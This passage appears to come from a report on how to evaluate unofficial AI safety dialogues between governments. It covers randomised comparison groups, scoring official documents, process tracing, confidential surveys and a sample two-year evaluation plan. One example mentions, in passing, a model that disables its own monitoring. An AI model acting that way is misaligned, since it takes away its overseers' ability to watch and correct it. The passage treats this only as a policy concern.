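Officials might resent being excluded by a lottery, so organisers could instead invite everyone and randomly assign half to attend this year and half next year. The second half would serve as the comparison group until it attends. Its members may start reading about AI risk to prepare, however, which would make the first meeting look less effective than it was. The comparison also ends after a year, so this method can't be used to test whether the effects last longer.

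A comparison can also understate a dialogue's effect if participants share what they learned with the comparison group. Suppose participants gain 10 points and then brief their colleagues, who gain 4. If those colleagues make up the comparison group, the estimated effect falls to 6. Evaluators can avoid this by randomly selecting offices instead of individuals. Organisers would invite one person from each selected office and nobody from the others. Evaluators could then directly measure how much participants pass on by comparing their colleagues with staff in the offices that were not selected.

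### Reading what governments write

Most of the senior people whom dialogues are meant to influence will never fill in a survey, but they give speeches and sign documents. An evaluator can collect these from before and after a dialogue and score how each one treats a risk. For example, a text might get 0 if it doesn't mention loss of control, 1 if it only names it, 2 if it explains how it could happen, and 3 if it also discusses the evidence and what remains uncertain. Counting keywords would miss these differences, and in Chinese documents it also wouldn't distinguish control of a model from political control.

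Two people should score each text separately, without knowing its date or whether its author's office sent anyone to a dialogue. They also have to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose each person decides that 10% of passages mention loss of control, and their decisions match on 90% of passages. Two people who each chose 10% at random would match on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of passages. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Perfect agreement would be 1 and chance agreement 0, so these two people need clearer instructions. A language model could make a first pass through thousands of documents if people checked a sample of its decisions.

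Even reliable scores don't show where an idea came from, since dialogues and governments draw on the same research. Unusual details are better evidence of an idea's source. For example, the American glossary sets the threshold for an existential risk at lasting harm to a fifth of humanity. If a government memo used that odd threshold, the glossary would be the obvious source.

### Who briefed whom

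An evaluator can also check whether participants pass on what they learned. Within a month of the dialogue, while memories are fresh, the evaluator could ask each participant whom they had briefed, for how long, and whether in person or in writing. The people they briefed could then take the same test as the participants. If participants score 70%, the officials they briefed score 50%, and similar officials whom nobody briefed score 45%, the briefings are conveying only a small part of what participants learned.

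The map should include ideas that never reached a government, because researchers who study only the ideas that did cannot tell how often ideas fail to get there. Paffenholz and Hashem (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, examine both effective transfer and the obstacles to it in unofficial talks about the wars in Yemen and Syria.

### Process tracing

Some of the most important effects may happen only once, as when an official persuades a minister. Investigators can use process tracing to study a single case, where statistics can't help. They list the steps by which a dialogue could have caused a decision, then look for the evidence each step would have left.

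Suppose a ministry starts requiring companies to report any model that disables its own monitoring, six months after one of its officials attended a dialogue. An investigator starts with a 20% estimate that the dialogue caused the new requirement. The official's attending and liking the idea should raise that estimate only a little, because people at that ministry might have liked it anyway.

The investigator then finds a memo that the official wrote the week after the dialogue, before any such incident had made the news. It proposes the rule, credits a particular session, and copies an unusual definition from that session's unpublished notes. The ministry's previous draft contained nothing similar. If evidence this specific would turn up 30% of the time when the dialogue made the difference and 1% of the time when it did not, the probability becomes

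(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 88%.

Failing to find such a memo would lower the probability only from 20% to about 15%, because most influence of this kind leaves no record that outsiders can see. A draft from before the dialogue that contained the same rule would be evidence against influence, almost as strong as the memo would be in favor, regardless of what the participants remembered.

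An official's use of information that they could hardly have got elsewhere is also strong evidence. Founders Pledge cites Evangelista's finding that the Soviet military kept even basic figures on the balance of forces so secret that Soviet moderates had to get them from foreign contacts. A moderate who quoted such a figure in a policy debate would have given clear evidence of those contacts. Facts about AI are usually easier to find, so investigators will more often have to rely on dated drafts and unusual wording. Interviews, which the Carnegie study of China's AI safety institute used by the dozen, can help investigators find the right documents, but people tend to remember their own meetings as important.

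### Getting honest answers

Participants may reasonably fear that a survey will break the confidentiality they were promised. Removing names isn't enough in a group of 20, where there may be only one Chinese vice minister. An evaluator from a third country could hold the data, let participants choose their own code numbers, and publish only results pooled across meetings.

For the most sensitive questions, evaluators can add random noise to the answers. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell why any one person said yes. If 65% say yes, the true share is about (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 30%. With 150 people, this method roughly doubles the margin of error, which makes it too imprecise to be useful for a single dialogue. Delegates who suspect that the survey is an intelligence operation may also give the official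 answer whatever the coin shows.

Busy officials often don't answer surveys. Hatz and colleagues could draw on many thousands of local officials through CivicPulse, a non-profit that regularly surveys them, but a country may have only a few dozen senior officials who work on frontier AI. The best times to survey these officials are at registration and during the last session, with a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes. Later rounds will probably require a phone call from someone they know.

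Missing answers can make a dialogue look more effective than it was, because people who learned nothing may be less willing to take another test. If 20 people attend, 15 answer the follow-up and 9 of those have improved, the share of all attendees who improved could be from 45% to 70%. An evaluator should publish that range as well as the 60% among those who replied.

Changes in belief may fade within weeks, while changes in policy can take years, as the missile treaty did after the Pugwash conversations of 1964. A survey on the last day of a dialogue could therefore overstate the lasting effect on beliefs, and it would miss later effects on policy. The correct answers to survey questions can also change between rounds, since an AI behaviour that is only forecast in January may have been observed by December.

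### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose several organisers agree to run ten two-day meetings over two years for officials and company staff who are new to AI safety. Several would be needed because IDAIS alone has met only five times in two and a half years. For each meeting, they recruit 40 people willing to attend. An independent evaluator pairs people from different offices who have similar jobs, countries and technical training, then flips a coin to decide which member of each pair attends first. Over the ten meetings, this gives 200 people in each group. About 145 per group are enough, so the study would still be large enough if just over a quarter of each group dropped out.

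| When | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Six months before the first meeting | Writes the test with experts who disagree about AI risk, tries it on a few officials, and publishes a plan for the analysis |
| One month before each meeting | Surveys all 40 people, then draws lots |
| Last session | Surveys participants, and the waiting group in the same week |
| One month after | Asks participants whom they have briefed |
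| Three months after | Gives both groups a new version of the test, and tests a few of each person's colleagues |
| Twelve months after | Surveys both groups again, then the waiting group attends its own meeting |
| Two years after the last meeting | Scores documents from both groups' offices, and traces two or three policy changes in detail |

The organisers should not see the test questions, or they may teach participants the answers. The published plan should name one main outcome, because an evaluator who measures twenty things will probably find that one of them improved by chance. The best choice is the test score after three months, since participants will have had time to forget. Concern, priorities and beliefs about the other side would be secondary outcomes.

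If participants gained 8 points more on the test than the waiting group and their concern did not change, the meetings taught them something. If their concern rose but their scores did not, the organisers frightened them without informing them, and should spend more time on evidence. If participants learned a lot but their colleagues scored no better than staff in the waiting group's offices, the organisers should put their effort into briefings.

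Based on Founders Pledge's figures, ten dialogues would cost between $1 million and $3 million, though funders might spend much of that on such meetings anyway. The surveys and the second set of meetings for the waiting group would add to the cost. If organisers won't accept a lottery, the evaluator could compare participants with people who accepted an invitation but had to cancel because of a scheduling clash. This test is weaker, because people who cancel may be busier or less interested, but it would still show how much views had changed without the meeting.
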